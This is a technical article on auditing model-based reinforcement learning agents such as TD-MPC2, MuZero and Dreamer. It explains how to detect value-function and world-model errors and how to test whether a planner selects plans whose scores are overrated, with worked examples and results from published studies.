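| 8, 5, 5 | 8 | 4.5 | 4.05 | 1.77 |
| 8.1, 9, 10 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |

The spread in the first row shows that at least one estimate is wrong, because the same state can't be worth both 8 and 4.05, but it doesn't show which. The value function may overrate the starting state, or the world model may have predicted a worse next state than the real one.

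The three estimates in the second row are equal, so comparing them reveals no problem. But if the last state is really worth 2, the starting state is worth only 0.9² × 2 = 1.62, and all three estimates are 6.48 too high.

The imagined actions have to come from the policy that the value function evaluates, which for TD-MPC2 is the nominal policy. If the planner chose them, the later value estimates could rise only because the planner is the better policy.

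Randomness can also create a false warning. In the earlier example of an action that leads to a state worth 0 or 20, a perfect value function gives 9.9, but a single rollout of a perfect stochastic world model gives either 0 or 19.8, so the standard deviation of the two estimates is 4.95. The auditor should average many rollouts for each k before comparing the estimates, though fewer will do if the world model is deterministic. Filos and colleagues found that one sampled sequence of actions was enough for Muesli, an agent with a MuZero-style model.

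One rollout of n steps supplies all the estimates, so the check takes little compute. It also works on any latent state, including the imagined states at the ends of candidate plans, where the planner uses the value function. The auditor should start with an n close to the agent's own horizon, since a spread that appears only at depths the agent never uses may have no effect on its decisions.

### What the original experiments found

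Filos and colleagues first tested the measure on an empty five-by-five grid. A random policy starting from the bottom right gathered the data, and they removed every transition into the top left cell. The spread was higher at the missing cell than at the visited ones. With 20 imagined steps, the pattern resembled the disagreement among several value functions trained separately on the same data.

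They then trained Muesli on five games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates levels by program, so researchers can vary how many the agent trains on and hold others back. After 100 million frames, they measured the spread with n = 5. It was low on the training levels, however many there were, and higher on unseen levels. Agents trained on more levels showed less spread on unseen levels and played them better.

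The usual alternative is to train several networks on the same task, called an explicit ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as the warning. Each added network makes the ensemble larger, while the k-step estimates use the networks the agent already has. Filos and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated walking task in which they set all rewards below a threshold to zero, so the agent had to explore to find any reward. The planners in the last three rows of the table favoured actions with a high average estimate and high disagreement.

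| Agent | Return, threshold 0.3 | Return, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer without a planner | 570 | 80 |
| Planner using the average of the k-step estimates | 690 | 210 |
| The same, seeking disagreement among separate value functions | 980 | 280 |
| The same, seeking disagreement among values from separate world models | 730 | 210 |
| The same, seeking disagreement among the k-step estimates | 1,000 | 330 |

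With three runs per agent, the difference between 280 and 330 is well within the noise, and Filos and colleagues don't claim that their measure is better than an explicit ensemble.

This is good evidence that the spread rises in unfamiliar situations. An auditor wants to know whether the value is wrong and in which direction, and the evidence for that is weaker because a value function can generalise correctly to unfamiliar states and overrate familiar ones.

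### What later work has added

Later research has focused more on explicit ensembles. *Reading the Room* (2026) describes ensemble disagreement as the main source of uncertainty estimates for Dreamer-type world models. It also finds a sign of confusion in a single model's memory that, on one test, pointed in the opposite direction from ensemble disagreement. An auditor therefore can't assume that one warning signal is a substitute for another.

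*Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) derives an equation for how much a policy's value varies across the environments that remain plausible given the data. Solving it requires a probability distribution over environments, which the k-step check doesn't have. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) proposes carrying an uncertainty estimate through the imagined rollout, because each prediction becomes the input to the next.

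The most serious challenge comes from Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*. They trained Dreamer-type world models on four simulated control tasks, with five seeds each, and added an ensemble of five networks to measure uncertainty. When an imagined rollout started from an unfamiliar state, it tended to drift back towards latent states that were common in training. The ensemble's disagreement then fell, although the prediction was still far from what really happened. If the familiar states had high rewards, the model also overestimated the return. Berger and colleagues caution that their evidence for the drift is partly visual.

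They list Filos and colleagues' measure among the methods that assume uncertainty in latent space reflects the reliability of long rollouts, but they tested only ensemble disagreement. How badly the k-step check suffers is therefore unknown. The same drift would probably affect it, since the world model and value function are likely to agree about familiar states even if the real robot would have ended up somewhere else.

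### Why agreement is weak evidence

The Bellman error, which compares a state's estimate with the real reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, is the k-step check with k = 1 and the environment in place of the world model. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show how loosely it tracks value error. From the definition,

Bellman error = value error here − γ × average value error at the next state

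Errors in the same direction therefore mostly cancel. With γ = 0.99, a value function that is 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of 100 − 99 = 1. One that is randomly 1 too high or 1 too low at each state also has an average absolute Bellman error of 1. For this γ, if the absolute Bellman error averages 1 over the states the policy visits, the average absolute value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

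Imagining more steps reduces an overestimate only slowly. With a perfect world model and γ = 0.99, a constant overestimate of 100 shrinks to 100γ^k in V_k, which is still 95.1 after five steps. The standard deviation of the six estimates V_0 to V_5 is only 1.7. Halving the overestimate would take 69 steps, and few learned world models are reliable that far ahead.

Gaps in the data make Bellman error an even less reliable guide to value error. In the example with values of 8.1, 9 and 10, the first two states have no Bellman error because their value errors of 6.48 and 7.2 cancel exactly. Only data from the last state onward could reveal these errors. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if a dataset is missing even one transition that matters to the policy, a value function can fit the Bellman equation perfectly on all the data and still have an arbitrarily large value error.

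They also found large mismatches in practice, on five simulated robot tasks. One method trained the value function to minimise the Bellman error directly. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, repeatedly fitted the value function to targets that it held fixed for a while. These are the results for the humanoid:

| Training data | Method | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error, as a share of the average true value |
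|---|---|---|---|
| From the policy itself | Direct minimisation | 1.11 | 6% |
| From the policy itself | Fitted Q-evaluation | 45.58 | 2% |
| From a very noisy version of the policy | Direct minimisation | 0.07 | 63% |
| From a very noisy version of the policy | Fitted Q-evaluation | 483.69 | 10% |

With the noisy data, an auditor who chose the value function with the lower Bellman error would have picked the one with six times the value error. But Fujimoto and colleagues found that the two errors were strongly correlated among value functions trained by the same method and tested on data from the policy itself. An auditor could therefore use the Bellman error to compare saved copies of one agent, but not agents trained in different ways.

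Agreement among k-step estimates is even weaker evidence than a low Bellman error. The world model also predicts the next state and the reward, so its errors can cancel errors in the value function.

### Agents trained to agree

The check works best if the learned parts could have made different mistakes. Muesli trains the k-step estimates towards a different target for each k, and each target is computed partly from real rewards. Filos and colleagues argue that this makes the estimates more diverse. In the original Dreamer, the value function learned only from the world model's rollouts. If such a world model wrongly predicts that a robot can walk through a wall to reach a reward, the value function learns a high value for the states in front of the wall, and the k-step estimates agree because they all contain the same mistake. Before relying on the check, an auditor should find out how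 much real data goes into the value function's targets.

Some methods train for agreement directly. In *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021) trained Muesli with an added penalty for disagreement between the world model and the value function on imagined rollouts, and used it to update both. They kept the usual training on real data because the two can agree perfectly and still be useless, for example if the model predicts zero reward everywhere and the value function outputs zero everywhere.

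The agent's performance depended heavily on how the penalty worked. When training could change both sides of the comparison, the agent did badly on Atari games and Sokoban, a puzzle game, and Farquhar and colleagues suspect that it had learned such a useless solution. A version that held the target fixed learned faster than ordinary Muesli in all but one of the environments in that test. A refined version modestly improved the median score on the full set of 57 Atari games.

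Training for agreement can produce a better agent, but it also lets errors spread. In small random environments, Farquhar and colleagues started the reward predictor with deliberately wrong values. Under ordinary training on imagined rollouts, the wrong rewards could damage only the value function, but the agreement penalty allowed them to damage the world model too, which could then add further errors to the value function. The researchers warn that some bad starting values could reinforce themselves. For an agent trained this way, a low spread shows mainly that the training reached its target.

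### Values of states that cannot occur

A world model can predict a state that the environment never produces. The value function still assigns that state a value, but no real experience has corrected it. If training then moves a real state's value towards this one, the error spreads to states the agent does visit. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, call these hallucinated values. They studied Dyna, a family of agents that train the value function on imagined transitions as well as real ones.

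Aminmansour and colleagues used a test environment called BorderWorld, a 42 by 42 grid with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the middle. The reachable area is surrounded by a band of positions that the agent can never enter. They made the world model wrongly predict moves into this band, and they set every initial value to 1. The three methods that could update the values of real states towards those of imagined states soon stopped improving. Their agents went to the edge and kept trying to enter the band, where no experience could lower the false values. Two methods that used only the values of real states as targets learned to reach the goal. Both ran the world model backwards from a real state to work out what might have led there.

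Suppose γ is 0.9 and a real state beside the band is 20 moves from the goal. Its true value is 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14. After the value function is trained on the imagined move into the band, it estimates the state's value as 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A one-step check compares that estimate with the same product, so it finds no disagreement.

The BorderWorld result shows only that the failure can happen, because the researchers built in both the model error and the high starting values. They therefore repeated the comparison on three standard tasks with learned world models. In Catcher and Puddleworld, the three methods that could use imagined values as targets did worse than an agent with no world model. In Cartpole, two of the three did better than that agent. One of the methods that avoided imagined values also did badly in Puddleworld, probably because it passed information back only one step at a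 time. Hallucinated values are therefore a plausible cause of the failures, but not the only one.

Training the world model further on new data did not reliably solve the problem. An agent that pursues a falsely high value gathers data nearby that may correct the world model, but a falsely low value keeps the agent away, so it never gathers the data that would correct the mistake.

Agents outside the Dyna family can have the same problem. MuZero's value targets include the search's estimates, which depend on the values of imagined positions. TD-MPC2's planner uses the value of the imagined state at the end of every plan, so a hallucinated value can directly affect which plan it chooses.

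### Rewards predicted for imagined states

The reward predictor has a similar weakness, because developers usually train it on real states but the planner applies it to imagined ones. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) demonstrates this with a simple video game called Shooter. The agent receives a reward of -1 for firing a bullet, 10 for hitting a target and 20 for hitting its centre. The screen shows an explosion after each hit.

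The world model predicts each pixel from a small area around it in the previous image. The area is too small to show both the target and the approaching bullet, so the model generates a misshapen explosion that never appears in the real game. A reward function that detects proper explosions returns 0 for this one, so a shot that would earn 20 in the real game appears to lose 1. The reward function is correct on every real screen, so testing it on real screens would not reveal the problem.

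Talvitie tried three kinds of reward function with this flawed world model. Planning failed with a perfect reward function written from the rules of the game, and did poorly with a reward predictor trained only on real screens. The third was a reward predictor trained on imagined screens, each paired with the real reward after the same actions. The agent performed about as well as one planning with a perfect model when it used this predictor and a world model also trained on its own imagined screens.

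The right test is therefore to run the side-by-side rollout already used for the world model and compare the rewards at each step. For deterministic environments and actions chosen without looking at the state, Talvitie proves that the discounted sum of the absolute differences in reward bounds the average error in predicted return. This bound is tighter than one obtained by adding the separate errors of the reward predictor and the world model, because a wrong imagined state adds no error to the predicted return if its predicted reward is right.

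An auditor can divide each difference into two parts, in the same way as the error in a plan's last term:

r̂(ẑ) − r = [ r̂(ẑ) − r̂(z) ] + [ r̂(z) − r ]

Here r is the real reward, and ẑ and z are again the imagined and the encoded latent state. If the real reward is 0.5 and the reward predictor outputs 0.9 from ẑ and 0.55 from z, the total error is 0.4. The wrong imagined state accounts for 0.35 of it and the reward predictor's own error for 0.05. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives upper bounds for both parts. The bound on the reward predictor's contribution to the error in return grows in proportion to the horizon, while the bound on the contribution from wrong imagined states can grow with the square of the horizon.

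The error can make an action look better or worse than it is. In Shooter, it makes a good action look bad. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) reports that a world model for driving predicted extreme penalties, such as those for collisions, more often than they occurred. Exploitation, however, requires an overestimate, such as the inflated returns that Berger and colleagues found.

The k-step check can detect a wrong imagined reward if the value function was trained on real rewards. In Shooter, V₀ would then include the 20 points for a hit and the later estimates would not, so the spread would be large. If the value function was trained on the imagined rewards, all the estimates would leave out the 20 points and agree, so the check would not detect the error.

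### Choosing which states to test

An auditor should use a large spread to choose states for testing against the environment, but shouldn't exclude a state because its spread is small, since every failure described above can occur even when agreement is perfect.

1. Compute the spread for many latent states, including the ends of candidate plans.
2. Select the states with the largest spread, and a random sample of the others.
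3. Measure the value error of both groups with real runs.
4. Compare how often the value function is badly wrong in each group.

The random sample shows whether the check works for the agent under audit. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) describes what can happen without such a comparison. A simulated robot had to steer among moving obstacles, and its planner penalised plans on which an ensemble of world models disagreed. As the penalty increased, the collision rate rose from 26 to 34 per cent. Disagreement was only weakly related to danger, since a state that led to a collision had higher disagreement than a safe one only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

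Wang recommends rejecting any signal that scores below 65 per cent on this comparison. The result applies to robots that see only part of their surroundings and face abrupt penalties such as collisions. Wang considers disagreement a more sensible guide in simpler environments. The same comparison works for the k-step spread, with large value errors in place of collisions.

Suppose an auditor computes the spread for 1,000 states, then tests the 50 with the largest spread and 50 drawn at random from the other 950. The value function is badly wrong in 30 of the first group and 5 of the second. The check helps, because bad errors are six times as common among the states it flagged. But at the random sample's rate of 10 per cent, about 95 of the other 950 states are also badly wrong, so the check missed about three quarters of the badly wrong states.

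## Testing whether the planner selects errors

Most errors in an agent's learned components do no harm, because they affect plans the planner would have rejected anyway. The harmful errors cause the planner to choose a bad plan. An auditor can look for them by comparing the chosen plan with rejected ones, giving the planner more search and measuring how the real return changes, and replacing learned components with ground truth to see whether the agent chooses better. All of these tests require knowing a plan's true value, which takes some care to determine when the agent never carries out its plans.

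### What a plan is really worth

TD-MPC2 scores a plan by predicting the return from taking all H of its actions and then following the nominal policy. It executes only the first action before planning again, so the return the robot actually earns is not the one predicted. To test the score, the auditor executes the whole plan from a saved state, hands control to the nominal policy and averages the returns of several runs, as in the test of imagined final states. Here, however, each return is counted from the saved state and includes the rewards earned during the plan.

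The plan's score error is its score minus this average. Leaving the planner on would distort the error, just as it distorts a test of the value function. *GEM-MPC* (2026), which presents another planner of this kind, points out that planning data depends on the world model and value function in use when the data was generated. Plans stored during training carry outdated scores, so the auditor should rescore them with the copy of the agent under test.

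The procedure depends on the agent. MuZero's value function estimates returns from play with search, so the auditor should keep search on after the plan ends. DreamerV3 has no list of candidate plans, but an auditor can treat saved copies of its actor as the competing plans.

A choice with a large score error may do no harm. If the chosen plan and a better rejected plan begin with the same action, the robot does the same thing either way, and the next search may correct the rest. To measure the harm, the auditor returns to the saved state for each plan, takes only its first action and then lets the agent continue planning and acting as usual. The difference in outcome between the two plans is the loss in normal use, which tells the auditor whether a fault found through score errors matters.

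### Comparing the chosen plan with rejected ones

From each saved state, the auditor tests the chosen plan and a random sample of the rejected ones. If the chosen plans are overrated by more than the rejected ones, the planner is picking plans partly for their errors. That alone does not establish exploitation, because the selection effect produces the same difference when all the plans are equally good. The auditor therefore also counts value inversions among the tested plans. For each state, the results should include:

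- the chosen plan's score error minus the average score error of the rejected plans
- the share of tested pairs that the scores rank in the wrong order
- the real return of the best tested plan minus that of the chosen plan

The last figure is easy to overstate because the auditor is now choosing the highest of several noisy estimates. If ten plans are equally good and each measured return has a standard error of 2, the plan with the highest measured return will look about 3.1 better than average. The auditor can avoid this bias by using one set of runs to pick the best rejected plan and a separate set to measure its return.

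The point in the search at which a rejected plan appeared also matters. TD-MPC2 narrows its search over six rounds, so by the last round most candidates resemble the winner and share its errors. Suppose first-round candidates are overrated by 1 on average, last-round candidates by 6 and the winner by 7. The winner then looks almost normal when compared with last-round candidates, because the gap is only 1, but the gap of 6 from first-round candidates shows that it is clearly overrated. The sample of rejected plans should therefore include first-round candidates and the plans that the nominal policy supplied.

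This comparison can reveal faults that ordinary accuracy tests miss. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studies planners that maximise a reward learned from preference labels. It scored the planner's 256 proposals at states along the path of an imitation-trained policy, using both the learned reward and the true reward. In a drawer task, a reward learned from 500 labels had an accuracy of 0.88 on held-out data, but its correlation with the true reward on the proposals was only 0.07. For a one-legged hopping robot, the learned reward correlated poorly with the true reward on the labelled data (0.08 per step) but much better on the proposals (0.66).

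If scores and true rewards are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the best-scoring of 256 proposals beats the average proposal by about 2.8ρ standard deviations of true reward. With the correlations above, that is 1.9 standard deviations for the hopper and 0.2 for the drawer. In this model, selection raises expected true reward whenever ρ is positive, yet on the drawer with synthetic labels, true return fell under search. This may be partly because the proposals came from familiar states, whereas a planner in control can move the robot to states where the scorer does worse. An auditor should therefore also sample decisions from episodes in which the planner has been acting for a while.

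The auditor should also add states where the candidate plans lead to clearly different outcomes. In a sample spread evenly over the episode, the choice of plan would hardly matter in most states. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) added noise to the variable that identifies the active goal in an otherwise perfect model of a small navigation task. Of 240 episodes, 197 succeeded, 35 ended in a hazard and 8 ran out of time. The outcome depended on whether the noise flipped the model's belief about the goal at the few decision points after a door, and total prediction error did not reflect this.

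Spieler and Behnke found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, over three seeds and ten test episodes per seed. They concluded that the policy may not exploit its model, probably because the horizon is short and the agent replans at every step. This is reasonable evidence, since exploitation requires choosing a plan whose predicted return is too high. However, overestimates and underestimates can cancel in an average, and Acrobot Swingup is also the task where the planner improved least on the nominal policy in their earlier comparison. They also note that models of other environments may be less accurate.

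### Raising the search budget

If a planner is exploiting errors, a stronger planner should exploit them more. The auditor can raise the number of candidates or rounds in TD-MPC2, the number of simulations in MuZero, or the number of optimisation steps in a gradient-based planner. It is best to change one setting at a time and leave the horizon until last, because a longer horizon also changes how much of the score comes from the value function. At each setting, the auditor records the chosen plan's score and its real return from the same saved states.

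| Predicted return | Real return | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The search finds better plans, although it may still overrate them |
| Rises | Stays level | The selection effect, or improvements that exist only in the model |
| Rises | Falls | Exploitation |
| Stays level | Stays level | The search had already found its best plan |

A rise in predicted return is weak evidence on its own, because the selection effect grows with the number of candidates even if the real return stays the same. The evidence needed is a fall in real return that exceeds the variation between seeds.

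Testing whole episodes is also useful because small losses can build up. This requires a third curve, the agent's score for what the robot actually did. *Goodhart in the Planner* found that this curve can rise or fall while the true return falls. On the drawer task with synthetic labels it rose sharply, which the paper interprets as the planner finding states that the scorer overrates. On a task with a sliding plate, and with human labels, it fell. The paper interprets this as the planner repeatedly choosing plans that scored well when it made them but no longer did when it planned again. An auditor who plotted only the score of the executed episode would see it fall along with the true return in those cases and might miss the exploitation, so the audit also needs the scores at the moment of each decision.

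*CriticJEPA* (2026) comes close to the ideal form of this test. It froze a world model for a maze task with a simulated four-legged robot and used a gradient-based planner to reduce the predicted distance to a subgoal. At 720 saved states, it compared the predicted and executed outcomes of the same short action sequence, usually ten steps long, after 0, 10, 30 and 90 optimisation steps. The extra optimisation mainly improved the model's score, while the executed outcome stalled. This matches the second row of the table. Most of the later optimisation was wasted, which is less serious than harm.

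A gradient-based planner follows the gradient of the predicted score. That score is the true score plus an error, so its gradient is the true gradient plus the gradient of the error. A small error can have a steep gradient. If an error rises from −0.1 to 0.1 when an action changes by 0.02, its average slope is 10, and a true objective with a slope of 1 has little influence on the direction of search. For a planner that only compares sampled plans, the same error changes the difference between two scores by at most 0.2.

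*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019) gives an early example from a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. A gradient-based planner optimised the valve settings in a model trained on records from a conventional controller. The planned settings jumped abruptly, and the predicted course of the process differed widely from the real one. The paper calls planning "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model".

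You also can't tell from predicted scores which of two models is safer to plan with. In *Prediction and Control with Temporal Segment Models* (2017), the same optimisation reached similar predicted rewards under several learned models of a robot arm. When the arm executed the plans, those made with two baseline models fell far short of their predicted rewards. In the predicted trajectories for the pushing task, objects moved without being touched, or the arm passed through them. Plans made with the paper's own model and restricted to familiar actions earned close to their predicted rewards. The arm executed each plan to the end without replanning, so the result probably overstates the harm to an agent that replans.

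### Where more search helps and where it hurts

Stronger search does not always lower performance. MuZero kept improving in Go with searches up to a hundred times longer than those used in training, while in Atari its gains levelled off and its play then declined only slightly. Schrittwieser and colleagues presume that the difference arises because the model is less accurate in Atari.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the same question more broadly. They trained MuZero on eight tasks, including robot control, Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 9×9 Go. They then varied the number of test-time simulations on every task except Go, going up to 625, compared with 10 to 50 in training. Normal search beat no search by a median of 7.4 percentage points. At 625 simulations, the median reward was 4.7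 points below that of normal search. Reward rose with more search on Acrobot and Sokoban, fell on Minipacman (a simplified Ms. Pacman), and showed no reliable trend on the other four tasks. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that compounding model errors may have caused the overall decline. They plotted reward but not the search's own estimates, which the budget test also requires, so their results can't separate exploitation from a search that became less informative.

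On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100, an agent that trained with search but acted without it at test time scored 33 on Acrobot and 56 on Go. Switching the planner off to avoid exploitation would therefore greatly reduce performance on these two tasks.

Hamrick and colleagues also limited the depth of the search tree during training and then tested the policy network without search. Depth made little difference on most tasks, and a depth of two was enough to play reasonably even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees still helped in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, but hurt in Minipacman, where the rank correlation between depth and reward was −0.88. Too many simulations during training also weakened the policy on many tasks. An auditor who varies the search only at test time will miss this harm, because it is already in the policy network.

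A moderate amount of search also did best in a recent agent for robot arms. *Q-Learning with World Models* (Dong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) combines a policy and value function trained only on real experience with a tree search through a world model. At each step, the policy proposes several actions, the world model predicts the state each would lead to, and the process repeats from the predicted states. The agent learned faster than the same algorithm without search on three manipulation tasks, most clearly on the hardest, which involves assembling a stand and hanging a tool on it.

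The tree search generally performed best when it looked two steps ahead, and the number of branches it kept hardly mattered. Considering more candidate actions helped at first, but very large numbers could reduce performance. Dong and colleagues say this is likely because many candidates amplify errors in the world model and the value estimates. This explanation is plausible, but they did not compare the scores of the chosen actions with real returns. The search also collected the training data, so each setting affected what the agent learned as well as how it chose actions.

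Their best settings also give imagined outcomes little weight. The score of an action is the average of the value function's direct estimate and an estimate from the imagined future, which the search multiplies by a factor λ at each step. With λ = 0.2 and a depth of two, the weights on the value estimates are 0.5 for the current state, 0.05 one step ahead and 0.01 at the end of the tree. The direct estimate therefore has 89 per cent of the total weight. Errors in the world model can change such a planner's choice only when the direct estimates of the candidate actions are close. That may be part of why the search is safe to use. It also makes the result weak evidence about planners like TD-MPC2's, which put most of the weight on the imagined final state.

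### Selection repeated at every step

Searching for solutions to mathematical problems needs no world model, so it isolates the effect of a faulty scorer. A language model proposes next steps, and a process reward model (PRM), a network trained to judge partial solutions, selects which ones to keep. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses how often such a search abandons every partial solution that could still succeed.

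Their theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the top-scoring candidate is a dead end. The bound multiplies the probability that every viable candidate scores below some cutoff by the probability that at least one dead end scores above it. More dead ends make the second event more likely. To see the size of the effect, suppose that viable candidates are truly better by 1 and that all scores have independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. Direct calculation gives:

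| Viable candidates | Dead ends | Probability that a dead end scores highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 74% |
| 4 | 60 | 64% |
| 1 | 63 | 89% |

A wider search helps if it adds good candidates at the same rate as bad ones, but it hurts if nearly all the extra candidates are bad. The quality of the source of candidate plans therefore matters as much as the quality of the scorer. In TD-MPC2, the candidates come from the nominal policy and the planner's current best guess.

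The risk then compounds, so if each step has at least a 10 per cent chance of losing every viable solution, at most 35 per cent of searches survive ten steps. This applies only partly to a robot, which replans and can often recover from a poor action, except when the agent can't undo the action, such as falling or pushing a box into a corner in Sokoban. In those cases it applies fully.

In Joo and Klabjan's experiments with two language models and four sets of problems, step-by-step search was more accurate with 64 candidates than with 16 in all eight combinations. The harm from the scorer's errors appeared in a comparison with writing complete solutions and keeping the one with the highest score. Step-by-step search with 16 candidates did worse than writing 16 complete solutions in six of the eight cases, and with 64 candidates it did worse in three. Some of the differences are small, and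 two of the problem sets contain only 30 problems each. The theorem describes a way that selection amplifies errors, but it does not predict that accuracy must fall as the search grows.

They also added random noise of known size to the scores on 100 problems. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduced the accuracy of the ordinary search by 12.7 per cent of its starting level, compared with 1.4 per cent for a variant that also prefers candidates that differ from one another. An auditor could run the same test on a planner to measure how much real return it loses for a given amount of scoring error. The test would probably understate the danger, because similar plans share real errors, whereas the added noise is independent from plan to plan.

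An exact scorer removes this particular problem. *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses tree search while training a language model on mathematics and checks each final answer for correctness, so the search can't favour a wrong answer because its score is too high. The trained model averaged 62.95 per cent accuracy on mathematical benchmarks, with 5.7 times less computing time than extending ordinary training. The paper doesn't compare the same search with a learned scorer, so the gain can't be credited to the exact check alone. The result fits the pattern that search is most useful when the scores are right.

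### Swapping modules, singly and together

After finding that the planner picks overrated plans, an auditor can then ask which learned part overrates them. The natural test, a module swap, can be badly misleading. If correcting the value function improves the agent's choices, the value function was not necessarily at fault, as a small example shows.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the planner imagines two steps before adding a final value, which it multiplies by 0.81.

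| Plan | Predicted rewards | Predicted final state | What is wrong | Score | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 1 | Valued at 5 | Nothing | 5.95 | 5.95 |
| B | 0 and 0 | Valued at 10 | The state is worth only 2 | 8.10 | 1.62 |
| C | 0 and 0 | Valued at 9, correctly | The plan really ends in a different state, worth 0 and valued at 0 | 7.29 | 0 |

The value function is wrong about plan B, and the world model is wrong about plan C. The planner takes B and gets 1.62. The auditor now corrects the parts:

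| Corrected part | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Chosen plan | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.95 | 8.10 | 7.29 | B | 1.62 |
| Value function | 5.95 | 1.62 | 7.29 | C | 0 |
| World model | 5.95 | 8.10 | 0 | B | 1.62 |
| Both | 5.95 | 1.62 | 0 | A | 5.95 |

Correcting the value function alone makes the agent perform worse, and correcting the world model alone changes nothing, but correcting both raises the return by 4.33. Both components contain errors, and when only one is corrected, the planner chooses the next overrated plan. An auditor who tested only one correction at a time could wrongly conclude that the world model is sound and that the original value function was fine or even protected the agent.

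The same four results are easier to interpret from the bottom up, starting with both parts correct and putting one learned part back at a time. With the learned value function, the planner takes B and does 4.33 worse than with both parts correct, and with the learned world model, it takes C and does 5.95 worse. Either error alone spoils the decision, so correcting only one of them can't help. A swap test should therefore cover every combination of learned and corrected parts, of which there are eight if the agent has a separate reward predictor.

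An auditor who needs a single figure for each part can average the effect of correcting that part over all the orders in which the parts could be corrected. This average is the Shapley value from game theory. Here it is about 1.4 for the value function and 3.0 for the world model. These figures add up to the full gain, but they don't show that correcting the value function first does harm, so they can't replace the table.

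The auditor corrects the world model by executing the plan in the simulator and applying the value function to the real final state. To correct the value function too, the auditor runs the nominal policy from that state. Correcting the value function alone is harder because it requires the true value of an imagined state, which may have no counterpart in the environment. The auditor can substitute a value function trained longer or on more data, but should label the result as an approximation.

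The auditor must also decide whether the planner may search again after a swap. Rescoring a fixed list of plans isolates the effect of the correction on one choice. A new search is closer to how the agent would behave, because the planner can find errors that the original plans did not exploit. If the two methods produce different results, the fixed list was too short to represent what the planner can reach.

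One learned component can also depend on another's faults. In Talvitie's Shooter game, the agent would perform worse if the true reward function replaced the reward predictor, which was trained on flawed images.

### Search with a perfect simulator

The study by Hamrick and colleagues also contains the best published example of a swap test. They replaced MuZero's learned model with the true simulator, left the value function and policy network unchanged, and varied the search budget again. The table gives the rank correlation between budget and reward, which is 1 if reward always rises with more search and −1 if it always falls. An asterisk marks a statistically significant correlation.

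| Task | Learned model | True simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.77* | 0.82* |
| Sokoban | 0.72* | 0.95* |
| Humanoid | 0.32 | 0.48* |
| Cheetah | 0.25 | 0.76* |
| Hero | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| Ms. Pacman | −0.23 | 0.97* |
| Minipacman | −0.39* | 0.46* |

With the simulator, more search stopped hurting in Minipacman and began to help on several other tasks, which suggests that the learned model was limiting the search. The correlations show the direction of the trend but not its size. Across tasks, the larger searches raised the reward over normal play by a median of only about two percentage points. Ms. Pacman's reward more than doubled, but the simulator gave the agent information that was not visible on the screen, such as when the ghosts would become dangerous again.

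A perfect model may bring only a small gain because the learned model was already good enough or, as in the three-plan example, because errors in the value function were also holding the agent back. Hamrick and colleagues found strong evidence for the second explanation when they replaced MuZero's usual search with breadth-first search, which tries all moves at one depth before going deeper and ignores the policy network. Performance collapsed with any amount of search, even with the true simulator. In Sokoban, which has five possible moves, a search of five simulations tries each move once and picks the one with the best result. This did much worse than following the policy network without search.

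Since the simulator was exact, the fault had to lie in how the search used the learned values. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that value errors are larger for moves to which the policy network assigns low probability, because the agent has rarely made them. Normal search seldom visits those moves, but breadth-first search visits every move and picks the one with the highest estimate. The breadth-first version also passed the highest value up the tree instead of the average, and chose its move by value instead of by visit count. Each of these changes makes the search more sensitive to a single overrated state, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

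The policy network can therefore protect an agent from errors in its value function. It can also protect the agent from errors in its world model. In experiments by He and colleagues, removing the policy network's guidance hurt performance more with the learned model than with the true one, except in Breakout. A swap test should include the policy network among the parts it swaps, even though the network assigns no scores.

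Hamrick and colleagues also combined a swap with the budget test in mazes that the Minipacman agents had not seen in training. With the learned model, reward rose very slightly up to about 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. With the simulator, it began to fall only at 3,125. Correcting the model raised the turning point by a factor of 25 but did not remove it, presumably because the value function and policy network were still wrong about the new mazes. An auditor who tests a swap at only one search budget can therefore reach the wrong conclusion about another, since at 125 simulations the remaining errors would have seemed harmless.

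### Running all the tests on one agent

No published audit seems to run all three tests on a single agent. *Goodhart in the Planner* comes close, since it compares scores with true rewards across the planner's proposals and tracks what happens under search. *CriticJEPA* executes plans from saved states at several levels of optimisation. Hamrick and colleagues both vary the search budget and swap the world model, but leave out the predicted returns. The complete procedure is therefore a proposal combining parts researchers have tried separately, and nobody knows how often its tests would give conflicting results.

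The full set takes less work than three separate audits because the same runs can serve several purposes. For each tested plan, the auditor records the agent's score, the score after acting (which uses the real rewards and the value of the real final state) and the real return. The agent's score and the real return give the score errors and inversions. Picking the best plan by each of the three numbers gives three of the four rows of the swap table, if the corrected world model includes the rewards. Only the row with a corrected value function and a learned world model needs extra work.

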